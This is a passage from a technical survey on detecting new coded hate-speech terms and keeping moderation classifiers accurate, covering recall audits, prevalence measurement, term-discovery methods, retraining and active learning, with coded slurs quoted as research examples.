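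Platforms' published figures can hide the same gap. In 2021, over 97% of the hate speech that Facebook removed had been found by its software before any user reported it. Suppose users in the running example report 20 of the 200 missed posts, and the site removes them along with the 800 the detector caught. The detector then accounts for 98% of removals, although its recall is 80%. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and preferred prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The company measures prevalence by labelling a sample of the content that people saw. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

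Auditing unflagged posts is simple but takes a lot of work. If people read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, they will find about 20 of the 200 extreme posts the classifier missed. But a sample with 20 misses could easily come from a site with as few as 120 or as many as 300. Moderators have already confirmed 800 correct flags, so recall could be from roughly 73% to 87%.

That is precise enough to detect the new term. The sample would then contain about 41 misses, which implies a recall between 53% and 68%. But the audit would probably not reveal a fall from 80% to 75%, which adds only five misses to the sample. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many posts.

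Three people labelled each of the 240,000 random tweets in *HateDay*, and on average only 0.7% were hateful. In the Kenyan sample the share was 0.2%, or about 40 tweets out of 20,000. With 40 examples, an estimated recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

The results also show why random posts are worth the expense. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, averaged 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing research datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck. Part of this gap arises because hate is rare in random tweets, which lowers precision.

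Even a random audit will report that recall is fine if its labellers do not recognise a new code word.

### Sampling posts that are likely to be misses

Auditors can find more misses by concentrating on posts with suspicious scores, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling. In stratified sampling, they divide the posts into groups, read a sample from each and scale the results up to the group's full size. In an invented example, 8,210 of the unflagged posts have middling scores and contain 160 misses, while 90,000 have low scores and contain 40. If the auditors read 5,000 posts from each group, they will find about 97 misses among the middling scores and 2 among the low ones. Each miss found counts as 1.64 misses in the middling group and 18 in the low group, so the estimated total is still about 200. The likely range for recall narrows from 73–87% to roughly 75–85%.

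The advantage of sampling by score can disappear when a new term appears. If all the missed posts with the new term have low scores, most of the estimate will depend on about 16 missed posts found in the sample, each representing 18 posts. The range for recall is then about 52–70%, slightly wider than the 53–68% from a plain random audit of the same size. Sampling by score works best when the detector already gives the missed posts fairly high scores.

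Pinterest uses a more gradual version. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has measured prevalence there daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives items with very low scores some chance of selection. A language model labels the sample according to a written policy, people check some of its labels, and each result counts in inverse proportion to the item's chance of selection. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone. Samples typically contain 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to an area's usual level. Pinterest does not name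 the areas, so they may not include hate speech.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated what happens when the risk score becomes less accurate. The estimates stayed correct on average, but their margins of error grew by 27% and then by 63% as the score deteriorated. Relying too heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Violations with low scores become very rare in such a sample, and the few that appear have an enormous effect on the result.

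The language model's errors also distort measured prevalence. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of acceptable content as violating, measured prevalence is nearly double the true figure. Pinterest can correct for this with the formula used for the extreme share, replacing the detector's recall and false positive rate with the language model's. These rates must also be up to date, because the model's recall is lower than its last check showed if it has not learned a new slur. In many of Pinterest's policy areas, labelling decisions and changes of topic cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, and a larger sample would not reduce their effect.

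Prevalence can also stay flat while abuse of a particular group rises sharply. In The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), a Meta spokesman responded to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's finding that abuse of members of the US Congress had increased by saying that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". Meta uses a narrower definition, but both findings can be true even without that difference. The increase was 54,000 comments in six months, while Meta says that people post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. Meta reports prevalence to the nearest 0.01%, so an increase of that size might not show.

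### DriftGuard

Xin and colleagues' *DriftGuard*, whose measurements of lost recall appeared earlier, combines several monitors with an automatic update. It has five families of monitor, some with two measurements:

- **General drift** is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the frequencies of short character sequences.
- **Identity-related harm** is the change in how many comments attack someone's identity, and in their average score for such attacks. Both come from the dataset's annotations.
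- **Uncertainty** is the change in average entropy.
- **Toxic risk** is the change in the average toxicity score and in the share of comments that the detector classifies as toxic.
- **Missed content** is the change in the share of all comments that are toxic but that the detector classifies as harmless.

An update starts if any measurement exceeds its threshold. The table shows results for later comments from Civil Comments and for the move from Jigsaw's comments to DynaHate, a set of posts written by Vidgen and colleagues' annotators. Asterisks mark alarms.

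| Measurement | Threshold | Civil Comments | Jigsaw to DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Identity attacks, share | 0.005 | +0.033* | No annotations |
| Identity attacks, average score | 0.01 | +0.031* | No annotations |
| Entropy | 0.03 | +0.007 | +0.219* |
| Average toxicity score | 0.03 | −0.001 | +0.141* |
| Share classified as toxic | Not stated | −0.001 | +0.165* |
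| Share toxic but missed | 0.005 | +0.012* | +0.131* |

Xin and colleagues conclude that general drift measures can overlook changes that matter for safety. In their Civil Comments results, only monitors that used human annotations raised an alarm, although the researchers also tested some that a site could run without labels. The missed-content monitor used the true labels, which a live site would not have. The researchers suggest substitutes for these labels, such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but did not test them.

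The monitor for general drift may also be better than its results suggest, because its threshold was high. At 0.30, it did not respond even to a completely different dataset. A threshold of 0.05 would have triggered it in both tests, but might also have triggered it on many ordinary days. Both tests involved a real shift, so they do not show how often the system would raise false alarms.

After an alarm, *DriftGuard* selects 800 recent examples for further training:

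- 280 toxic examples with low toxicity scores
- 200 toxic examples that attack an identity and that the detector is likely to miss
- 200 harmless examples with high toxicity scores
- 120 examples with high entropy

DynaHate has no identity annotations, so other high-ranked examples filled those 200 places. The update uses LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Xin and colleagues compared the detector updated on this selection with the old detector and with one updated on 800 random examples, half of them toxic. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows the share of toxic posts in the test set, calculated by dividing the missed share by one minus recall.

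| Test and method | Recall | Toxic but missed | Accuracy | Implied toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, no update | 84.5% | 7.7% | 81.5% | 50% |
| Civil Comments, random examples | 85.0% | 5.0% | 82.4% | 33% |
| Civil Comments, selected examples | 87.8% | 6.1% | 83.3% | 50% |
| DynaHate, no update | 71.1% | 15.9% | 55.7% | 55% |
| DynaHate, random examples | 81.7% | 7.9% | 58.6% | 43% |
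| DynaHate, selected examples | 85.2% | 8.1% | 60.1% | 55% |

Xin and colleagues report that the selected examples gave higher recall than the random ones, but also a larger share of missed posts. These results cannot both be true on the same test set. The figures also imply different shares of toxic posts, although the researchers say they tested all methods on the same posts. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these figures are not good evidence that careful selection beats random selection.

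The comparison with no update has a different weakness. Xin and colleagues set the updated models' thresholds on new data, aiming for a recall of at least 85%, but kept the old detector's threshold, which they had chosen on old data. An updated model was therefore likely to end up near 85% recall even if it had learned very little. On DynaHate, the implied false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%, and macro F1 hardly changed, so lowering the old detector's threshold might have had much the same effect. DynaHate also tests a change of dataset rather than a change over time. On Civil Comments, recall rose by about three points while the implied false positive rate stayed near 21%, so the update probably helped a little there.

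Choosing the 800 examples also required knowing which candidates were toxic. That was easy in fully labelled datasets where about half the posts were toxic. In the running example, an auditor would have to read about 137,000 random unflagged posts to find 280 the detector had missed.

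## Finding new terms before the detector knows them

A site has to find new code words before an audit can measure how often its detector misses them. This search is called term discovery. A discovery tool lists candidate words or phrases for people to judge, rather than flagging posts. A wrong entry takes a reviewer a few minutes to check and affects no user, so the list can be useful even if many entries are wrong.

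Wu and colleagues published a tool of this kind in September 2026. According to Digital Hate Review, they leave it to researchers and practitioners to evaluate the words the tool finds, and they did not aim to build a better classifier. The journal also cites a study of 304 newspaper comments that equated Israel's actions with Nazism. Only one did so explicitly, while the others relied on coded language, irony, analogies and visual cues. A word list helps with only some of these.

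Dictionaries are an easier source, but they contain only terms somebody has already recorded. *Explain the Flag* (2026) took 11,310 English terms from Wiktionary, filtered them with a language model and had two legal professionals correct the results.

### From seed phrases to candidates

Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, in *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection*, describe a method that they developed at American University to find antisemitic phrases. It rests on a hypothesis from an earlier version of the work, *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024), that people who already use coded terms will invent new ones when the old ones cannot express a new idea. New terms should therefore turn up near known ones. The best-performing version has five steps:

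1. **Seeds.** Analysts chose 16 known expressions, such as "New World Order", "cabal" and "Rothschild", and used them to collect 659 posts from lightly moderated platforms, including Telegram and GETTR.
2. **Key phrases.** A program lists every two- or three-word phrase made up only of nouns, names, adjectives and verbs. It calculates each phrase's TF-IDF in each post, keeps the highest value, and drops phrases whose highest value is below average.
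3. **Frequency.** It ranks the remaining phrases by how often they occur in the whole collection and keeps the top 200.
4. **Removal.** It deletes the seeds, two-word phrases that are part of longer ones, and phrases with openly Jewish-related words such as "zionist", which are not coded. This left 94 candidates.
5. **Comparison.** BERT, after further pretraining on 56,000 other posts collected with the same seeds, turns each candidate and its surrounding words into an embedding. The program measures how similar this is, on average, to the embeddings of 14 of the seeds. It repeats the comparison with ten context widths, from one to ten words on each side, and labels a candidate antisemitic if it scores above the median in nine of the ten.

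To check the labels, the researchers looked up the candidates in three glossaries and searched the web for any they didn't find there. By this standard, 29 of the 94 phrases were antisemitic. The method had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.83, which works out to 38 phrases labelled antisemitic, 24 of them correctly. A reviewer who read only those 38 would skip 56 phrases but miss 5 antisemitic ones. Picking 38 phrases at random would yield about 12 antisemitic ones.

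The correct finds included "white genocide" and "FEMA camps", a phrase from a conspiracy theory about plans to imprison Americans. The mistakes included "new york city", "plain sight" and "big part". Some of these errors came from the context. For example, "big part" appeared in a racist post that also attacked Zionists, so the words around it resembled those around the seeds.

The method excludes single words because the team could not filter them effectively, so it could never find "goyslop" or "skypes". Its cut-off is the median, so half of the candidates pass each comparison, however many are really antisemitic. As a result, it would still tend to produce a list of suspected phrases in a week with no new antisemitic ones.

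### Words that keep the same company

The last step depends on cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths keeps a word from scoring higher just for being common. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation also works with simple counts. In this invented example, each entry counts how often a word appears near "deport", "hate" or "call".

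| Word and source | "deport" | "hate" | "call" | Similarity to the known slur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known slur, extremist forum | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "skypes", extremist forum | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.92 |
| "immigrants", extremist forum | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| "skypes", ordinary posts | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0.05 |
| "skypes", both sources together | 6 | 5 | 15 | 0.46 |

For "skypes" on the forum, the top of the fraction is 8 × 6 + 6 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 72, and the lengths are 10 and 7.81, so the similarity is 72 / (10 × 7.81) = 0.92. The harmless word "immigrants" scores even higher, because a slur and the neutral name for the people it insults fit into the same sentences, and cosine similarity does not measure the difference in attitude. The last row shows why the source of the posts matters, since mixing forum posts with ordinary ones hides the coded use among many more mentions of video calls.

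Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, kept extremist and ordinary text separate. They collected articles from two white supremacist websites and about 400,000 tweets from the network of followers around the sites' authors, and compared them with about 10 million ordinary tweets. They built two kinds of embedding. In the one based on nearby words, "skypes" was still close to "chat" and "dropbox" in extremist text. In the one based on grammatical relations, such as being the object of the same verbs, "skypes" was close to "cockroaches" and "animals" in extremist text, and to "whatsapp" and "snapchat" in ordinary tweets.

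Taylor and colleagues counted a word as a strong candidate if at least one of its five nearest neighbours in extremist text was a known hate word and it was more frequent there than in ordinary tweets. This produced 55 strong candidates, and a looser test added 262 weaker ones. They then asked volunteers to rate posts containing ten words, including an open slur and "water" as controls. On posts from the extremist collection, the majority ratings had an F1 of 0.93 for hate speech. That suggests people can recognise a code word from its context, but the researchers had picked the ten words by hand, so the experiment does not show how many of the 317 candidates were code words.

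Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini measured this more directly in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*. They started from 749 known toxic words and added any word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to one of them. They checked the additions by hand and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. They had already removed such words from the seed list. A single harmless seed can bring in many other harmless words. For example, one published list of slurs contains "India", which is almost always just the name of a country, and the words most similar to it are the names of other countries.

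### Changes of meaning, circles of users and splitting themes

Comparing text from two periods can show that a word has changed, without any seed terms. In *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022) trained one set of embeddings on tweets from March 2019 and another on tweets from March 2020. The two sets use different coordinates, so they calculated a transformation to align them. A word's change score is the cosine distance between its old and new positions.

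They tested the scores on 21 words whose offensive use had grown, such as "karen", "simp" and "gammon", and on 21 similar words that had kept their meaning. With a cut-off of 0.5, precision was 1.00 and recall 0.87. These figures would not hold in a real search, because the median score of the other words in the vocabulary was 0.52. More than half of them would also pass the cut-off, leaving a reviewer with thousands of candidates. McGillivray and colleagues narrowed the search by multiplying a word's change score by the growth in its share of negative tweets, but they used the result as an input to a detector and did not test it as a list for reviewers.

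A year is also a short time for a word's average position to move. None of the uses of "beta" in the 2019 tweets was offensive. In the 2020 tweets, the team found that 8 of the 56 uses were insults for a weak man. The other 48 kept the word's average position close to where it had been.

A third signal is who uses a word. de Kock (2024), in *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*, studied 50 Reddit communities from the manosphere, a collection of movements hostile to women. The method starts from pointwise mutual information:

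PMI(user, word) = log [P(word | user) / P(word)]

P(word | user) is the word's frequency in one person's posts, and P(word) is its frequency across Reddit. If someone writes "foid", an incel insult for women, once in 1,000 words and Reddit users as a whole write it once in 10 million, the ratio is 10,000 and the PMI is 9.2. The method compresses each month's values into embeddings that place users and words in the same space. It sorts the users into five clusters and scores each word by its strongest link to any cluster in any month. Five clusters worked better than one because groups such as incels and pick-up artists have different vocabularies.

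de Kock tested the method on 1,803 words, 944 of which experts or existing lists identified as manosphere terms. Average precision was 0.77. Ranking words by their similarity to known terms, as in the toy example, scored 0.56, hardly better than the 0.52 expected from a random order. A simpler frequency statistic reached 0.68. Nearly all the test words outside existing lists were non-standard spellings or coinages, so the result says little about ordinary words with a new sense. The method gives each word a single score, whatever its meanings. It also finds the language of a group, which need not be hateful.

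In *Monitoring the evolution of antisemitic discourse on extremist social media using BERT*, Mustafa and Japkowicz (2024) looked for themes rather than words. Their program turns posts into embeddings and sorts the first batch into two clusters. With each later batch, it splits a cluster in two if the posts that fit that cluster poorly make up more than 15% of the batch. A reviewer then sees the most typical terms of each cluster.

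The program ended with nine clusters. One, about supposed Jewish control of culture, included terms such as "frankfurt school" and had split off from a cluster about control of the economy. Knowing where a cluster came from can give a reviewer some context that a word list lacks. But a split does not always mean a new theme. One cluster about the "Zionist Occupation Government" conspiracy theory had split off from another about the same theory. A cluster about wars included the terms "moon landing" and "ethnic foods". The researchers had no other method that tracks clusters over time to compare with, so they compared only their final clusters with those of standard methods. Theirs were about as well separated as those of the best practical alternative, which needed the number of clusters set in advance.

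### Asking a language model what a term means

A reviewer given a list of unfamiliar words still has to work out what they mean. In *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues tested whether language models can help, on words from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and an incel forum. They used de Kock's method to extract 3,050 candidate words from each forum and had an expert on each community label them after reading ten example posts. The experts accepted 1,401 words from the incel forum but only 399 from Stormfront.

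Seven open-weight models then classified the same candidates. The best, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had an F1 of 80.0% on the incel forum and 64.4% on Stormfront. Many incel terms are built from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", and without those terms its score there fell to 71.0%. Fuller instructions, including the forum's name and ideology, raised F1 by about ten points. With example posts, most models found more of the real terms but also accepted more ordinary words, perhaps because the prompt identified the posts as coming from an extremist forum.

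Example posts helped far more with definitions. The researchers had Llama-3.3 define 300 accepted terms from each forum, and experts checked the answers. The share of incel terms it defined correctly rose from 44.7% with only an explanation of in-group language to 90.3% with full instructions and ten posts per term. For Stormfront, the share reached 73.5% with ten posts, little better than with one. Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which context does not explain. The model expanded "KLASP" in a Stormfront post as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", but it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle".

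Examples can also mislead the model. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic joke about identifying as a helicopter, but all ten of the posts supplied were about actual helicopters. "Fob" can mean a key-ring attachment or be an insult for immigrants, and the model often got it wrong when it had little context. An expert had already accepted every term in this part of the study, so the results do not show how often a model invents an extremist meaning for an ordinary word. Such errors are a serious risk for a reviewer whose list is full of false candidates.

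Wan, Li and Huang (2026) tested newer models on a similar problem in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, using Chinese Google Maps reviews of restaurants and shops in which customers disguised complaints with coded language. The Chinese for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like "newspaper eat". DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of 0.78 at telling coded reviews from others, compared with 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-5-mini. Gemini found 92% of the coded reviews, but a third of the reviews it flagged were not coded.

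Coded reviews made up 12% of that collection but only 0.35% of ordinary restaurant reviews (19 of 5,391). If Gemini had the same error rates on ordinary reviews, only about one in twenty of its flags would be right. Even more recently, Firoozfar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on coded social media posts. These tests measure whether a model notices that a post is coded, not whether it can explain a term coined last month.

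### Scoring a list without an answer key

Without a complete list of the new terms in use, nobody can calculate a discovery method's true recall. The American University method's recall of 0.83 covers only the 29 antisemitic phrases that passed its first four steps. It excludes single-word terms, phrases that the program dropped for being too rare, and phrases in posts that the seeds did not retrieve.

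Existing lists are far from complete. The five published lists together supplied 483 of the 944 manosphere terms in de Kock's test. If de Kock had scored the methods against those lists alone, hundreds of correct finds would have counted as errors. Even the full set of 944 has gaps, because the experts saw only words that one of two leading methods had ranked highly.

The kinds of hateful terms a method can find depend on its seeds. A search that starts from sixteen antisemitic expressions will not find a slur against the Dinka. De Kock suggests that even within one ideology, similarity to known terms worked badly because the seeds were not varied enough. Adding each new find to the seeds and searching again helps, but it has limits. Wan and colleagues searched their reviews this way until no new expressions appeared, and ended with 184. Such a search stops when the known expressions lead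 to no others, so it can miss a group of coded expressions unconnected to them.

A term may also be new to the tool but already known to human analysts. Kikkisetti and colleagues counted "white genocide" and "deep state" as successes because neither was among the 16 seeds, although both were already in the glossaries the team used for checking. The researchers reasonably treat this as proof that the method can find real terms, but it does not show that the method would find them before human analysts do.

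Researchers could test that on archived posts. They could give a method only the seeds and posts available in, say, 2022, run it forward month by month, and record when each term that later became common first appears on its list. "Goyslop" would make a good test case, because it circulated on forums for years before it spread. The language model that supplies the embeddings would also have to date from 2022, because a newer one might have been trained on later uses of the terms. The researchers would also need to count the useless candidates a reviewer would have read before each term appeared.

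### Putting accepted terms into a detector

Reviewers need to see a term in use before accepting it. In their manual review, Franzese and colleagues read up to ten uses of each word from each of the two periods they compared. Ten uses can be enough to confirm that a word has an insulting sense, but not to estimate how common that sense is. A site needs that estimate to decide what it can safely do with the term.

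The quickest option is to add the term to a list of keywords and flag every post that contains one. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the posts mentioning "MTN" were insults, this rule would catch all of those insults with a precision of 10%. A term that a discovery tool identifies correctly can still be a bad keyword. "Central bank" and "klaus schwab", the name of the founder of the World Economic Forum, both counted as correct finds in the American University study, but a detector that used them as keywords would flag much of the financial news.

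McGillivray and colleagues' detector, which used a list of offensive words among other clues, flagged harmless posts because of offence-related words more often than it missed offensive posts because a word was not on the list. Two researchers agreed on the cause of 178 errors, of which 96 were the first kind and 20 the second. Adding information about changed meanings raised macro F1 only from 0.90 to 0.91.

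A less drastic option is to use the list as one of several inputs to the detector. McGillivray and colleagues' detector uses the share of a post's words that are on the list, and training gives that share a single weight. A newly added word therefore takes effect immediately, but it counts as much as the worst slur on the list. Ali and colleagues gave BERT a separate yes-or-no entry for each listed word. Training can then give "India" and a slur different weights, but a word that appears in no training post gets no useful weight.

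Ali and colleagues' results suggest that most of the benefit came from old words. One BERT model's accuracy, averaged over their six test sets, was 82.0% without a list, 88.7% with the original list and 89.3% with the updated one. They also ran their system on 76,378 tweets from 2021 and 2022. They highlight "typical sigma behavior" and "i am your local thot", from posts their system flagged and a commercial service did not, as examples of new toxic vocabulary. The first is mild mockery at most, and the second is a joke the writer makes about themselves.

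Kikkisetti and colleagues report a much larger gain from coded terms, but their figures are inconsistent. They tested two versions of BERT on 132 posts, 95 of them antisemitic. The version based only on known coded terms had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.97, about what flagging every post would achieve. They then combined it with an ordinary version, flagging any post that either one flagged, and report a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 1. This combination keeps all the false alarms of both versions, so its precision could not have exceeded about 0.74.

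Another approach is to make the detector depend less on single words. *Linguistic Patterns for Code Word Resilient Hate Speech Identification* describes a classifier that relies on patterns of wording and outperformed the methods it was compared with on three datasets. Such a classifier could catch an insult such as "deport the skypes" whatever noun comes last, but not a slogan like "Everywhere you go", whose wording is ordinary.

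An accepted term is most useful as a search term. A site can collect recent posts that contain it, have people who know both meanings label them, and use the labeled posts as training examples or as guidance for a language model. The sample for "MTN" would have to include many customer complaints, or the detector would learn to treat the company's name as the insult.

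## Updating a detector by retraining

Once people have labelled posts that contain a new term, a developer has to decide which older posts to train on alongside them. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023), a study of software that monitors computer systems, compares two methods. Full-history retraining adds the new examples to all the old ones. A sliding window drops the oldest examples as new ones arrive, so the training set stays the same size. A third option, incremental updating, continues training the existing detector on the new posts alone.

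### How much of the past to keep

| Schedule | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | The rule is unchanged and old forms of abuse keep coming back | Old uses of a word can swamp a new one, and costs grow |
| Sliding window | The rule or much of the vocabulary has changed | The detector loses rare or seasonal abuse that is absent from the window |
| Incremental updating | A new term is urgent and computing time is short | The detector can forget what it knew |

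Old examples can hide a new meaning even if their labels are still correct. Suppose the old training data contain 2,000 posts with "MTN", all from customers, and the latest month adds 200 more, of which 20 are insults. Only 0.9% of the posts with the word are extreme in the full history, compared with 10% in a window that covers only the latest month. A compromise is to keep all the posts but count each recent one ten times in the loss, which raises the weighted share to 5%.

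Florio and colleagues' Italian detector did better when trained on about 10,000 recent tweets than on about 11,000 older ones. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also reports evidence that relevant examples can outweigh a larger number of others. It describes an OpenAI classifier for text sent to and produced by the company's language models. Trained on about 90,000 public examples, the classifier scored 0.417 for hate on this traffic, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from the traffic raised it to 0.843. The public examples differed from the traffic in source and length, so the result shows the value of training on texts that resemble those the detector will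 see, and not only in their date.

Developers can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait for a drift alarm. Justen and colleagues conclude that performance can fall significantly in as little as four months, though their data included the start of the pandemic. Waiting for an alarm saves work in quiet periods, but an alarm that compares whole months of text will probably miss a single code word. A site can use both methods and retrain whenever its reviewers accept an important new term.

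### Choosing which posts to label

Nearly all of these schedules need newly labelled posts. Active learning tries to get more out of each label by letting the current detector help choose what people read next. Markov and colleagues' version, a production system of its time, worked as follows:

1. They drew a large random sample of recent traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest classifier.
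2. They picked texts in three ways: at random, from those scoring above a threshold, and from those scoring closest to 0.5.
3. They pooled the three selections and rebalanced them so that no one kind of traffic dominated. The sampling weight grew with the square root of a group's size, so a group 100 times as large got only 10 times the weight.
4. People labelled the selected texts, and the developers retrained the classifier and started again.

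Texts that the classifier scores highly supply examples of a rare class for retraining. Texts it is uncertain about help correct its decision boundary, and randomly selected texts keep ordinary traffic represented in the training data.

To test active learning, Markov and colleagues started from 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000. About 40% of the chosen texts broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of random texts. Hateful content made up 3.09% of the chosen texts and 0.17% of the random ones. At those rates, 6,000 labels would include about 185 hateful texts with active learning and 10 without it. The classifier also improved more in every category with the chosen texts than with random ones.

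Active learning's advantage over random sampling can disappear if hateful posts are already common in the pool. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied hostility to immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. After they used a language model to discard comments unrelated to immigration, 25,974 remained, of which roughly a fifth were hostile. They then compared four active learning strategies with random sampling, starting from 30 labels and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. None of the four reliably outperformed random sampling. A random sample of 530 comments from such a pool already contains about 100 hostile ones.

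Machine labels can also make retraining cheaper. Hakimi and colleagues paid $316 for 3,800 human labels and $28 to have GPT-5.2 label the whole pool of comments. One classifier had a macro F1 of 0.726 when trained on the human labels and 0.771 when trained on the machine labels, and two of the other three classifiers also did better with the machine labels. The test comments came from the same period as the training comments, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-5.2 would label next year's slurs correctly. GPT-5.2 also labelled comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 49 percentage points.

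### Posts that never reach a labeller

If active learning selects only flagged and uncertain posts, it misses insults that the detector confidently scores as acceptable. In the earlier "MTN" example, people would see 40 of the 100 insults but not the 60 that the detector scored 0.03, the same score it gave customers' posts. Pseudo-labeling is worse, because the detector itself would label those 60 acceptable.

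*Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, shows how natural it is to select training examples by the model's own scores. To get more examples of two rare labels, the researchers took the comments to which their model most confidently gave those labels, and then the comments where it was uncertain between labels. This improved the model, but neither selection could include an example of the rare labels that the model had confidently put in another class. Audits can have the same problem. To check its annotators, OpenAI's team drew ten texts labelled as violations and ten with scores above 0.5 in each category. Neither group would include a hateful text that an annotator had marked as acceptable and the classifier had scored at 0.03.

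Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured the blind spot using classifiers for hate against religious groups. Such hate made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. The first 50 hateful examples all targeted Muslims. Each method then selected 1,000 more comments to label over ten rounds, and they repeated the experiment 25 times.

| Method of choosing comments | Hate against Muslims caught | Hate against other religions caught | F1 |
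|---|---|---|---|
| Scores closest to 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Random | 49% | 17% | 0.13 |
| Least like the labelled comments | 53% | 55% | 0.16 |

Discriminative active learning, the method in the last row, trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones and selects the comments this classifier rates most likely to be unlabelled. It does not use the detector's scores. The method found 101 hateful comments for labelling, 94 of which targeted groups missing from the first examples. Selecting comments with uncertain detector scores found 69 hateful comments, about 27 of which targeted those groups.

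The blind spot only partly explains why choosing uncertain comments worked poorly. Even when the first examples covered all the religions, the classifier trained with that method caught only 5% of the hate. All the methods also had a precision below 20%. On a second task, sorting news articles by topic, nearly every method recovered a topic that the first examples had left out, perhaps because sports articles are easy to recognise once people have labelled a few. Finding coded insults is more like the hate task, which was harder. Discriminative active learning might also miss the 60 "MTN" insults, because they look like customers' posts, which people have already labelled in large numbers.

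Random sampling gives every post a small chance of being labeled. If 60 of a site's 100,000 posts contain insults and people label 1,000 posts at random, there is a 55% chance that they see none of the 60. *Hotter and Colder* (2025) describes a more targeted check on Icelandic blog comments. A language model rated about 800,000 comments, and crowd workers mainly labeled those it rated very likely or very unlikely to be harmful. This can reveal harmful comments that the model confidently rated as harmless, although most comments with very low ratings are harmless.

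Users can report an insult whatever score the detector gives it, but only if they understand it and object to it. Nobody will report it on a forum where everyone approves. Once reviewers know the term, they can search for it and need neither remedy.

Training a classifier on labels from language models may make its errors harder to catch if a site sends only uncertain posts to people for review. In Hakimi and colleagues' experiment, classifiers trained on people's labels made 2–14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. The share was 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with labels from Qwen3.5, another language model.

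### How learning a new term can erase an old one

The main risk of incremental updating is forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data. This can happen because training reduces error only on the posts it uses. A transformer passes every post through the same weights, so changes that help it detect a new insult can also alter the scores of posts that share no words with that insult.

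Forgetting can also happen through a single word. In an invented example, a detector scores short posts that contain either "Skype" or "MTN" and no other clues. After enough training, its score for each word equals the share of training posts with that word that are extreme, and it flags posts that score above 0.5.

The old data contain 100 posts with "Skype", of which 80 are insults, and 100 with "MTN", all from customers. A new batch has 100 posts with "MTN", of which 70 are insults, and 10 with "Skype", all about video calls.

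| Training data | Score for "Skype" | Score for "MTN" | Insults the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old posts | 80/100 = 0.80 | 0/100 = 0 | Only "Skype" |
| New posts alone | 0/10 = 0 | 70/100 = 0.70 | Only "MTN" |
| New posts and 50 old ones | 20/35 = 0.57 | 70/125 = 0.56 | Both |
| New posts and all 200 old ones | 80/110 = 0.73 | 70/200 = 0.35 | Only "Skype" |

When the detector is retrained on the new posts alone, it learns to catch "MTN" but stops catching "Skype". Adding a quarter of the old posts, 25 for each word, lets it catch both. Adding all of them makes it miss "MTN" again, because the old posts from customers outnumber the insults.

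### Replay, weight penalties and added modules

Mixing stored examples into new training data, as in the third row of that table, is known as replay. Senarath and Purohit (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, write the combined loss as

L = L(new posts) + λ · L(replayed posts)

where λ sets how much the old posts count. Replay is simple, but a site has to keep old posts, which may raise privacy problems. A small store may also contain too few examples of each kind of abuse.

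Weight penalties need no stored posts during the update. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight is for the old task and makes it costly to change the important ones. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Learning of Hate Speech Classification on Social Media*, give the penalty, which makes the full loss

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

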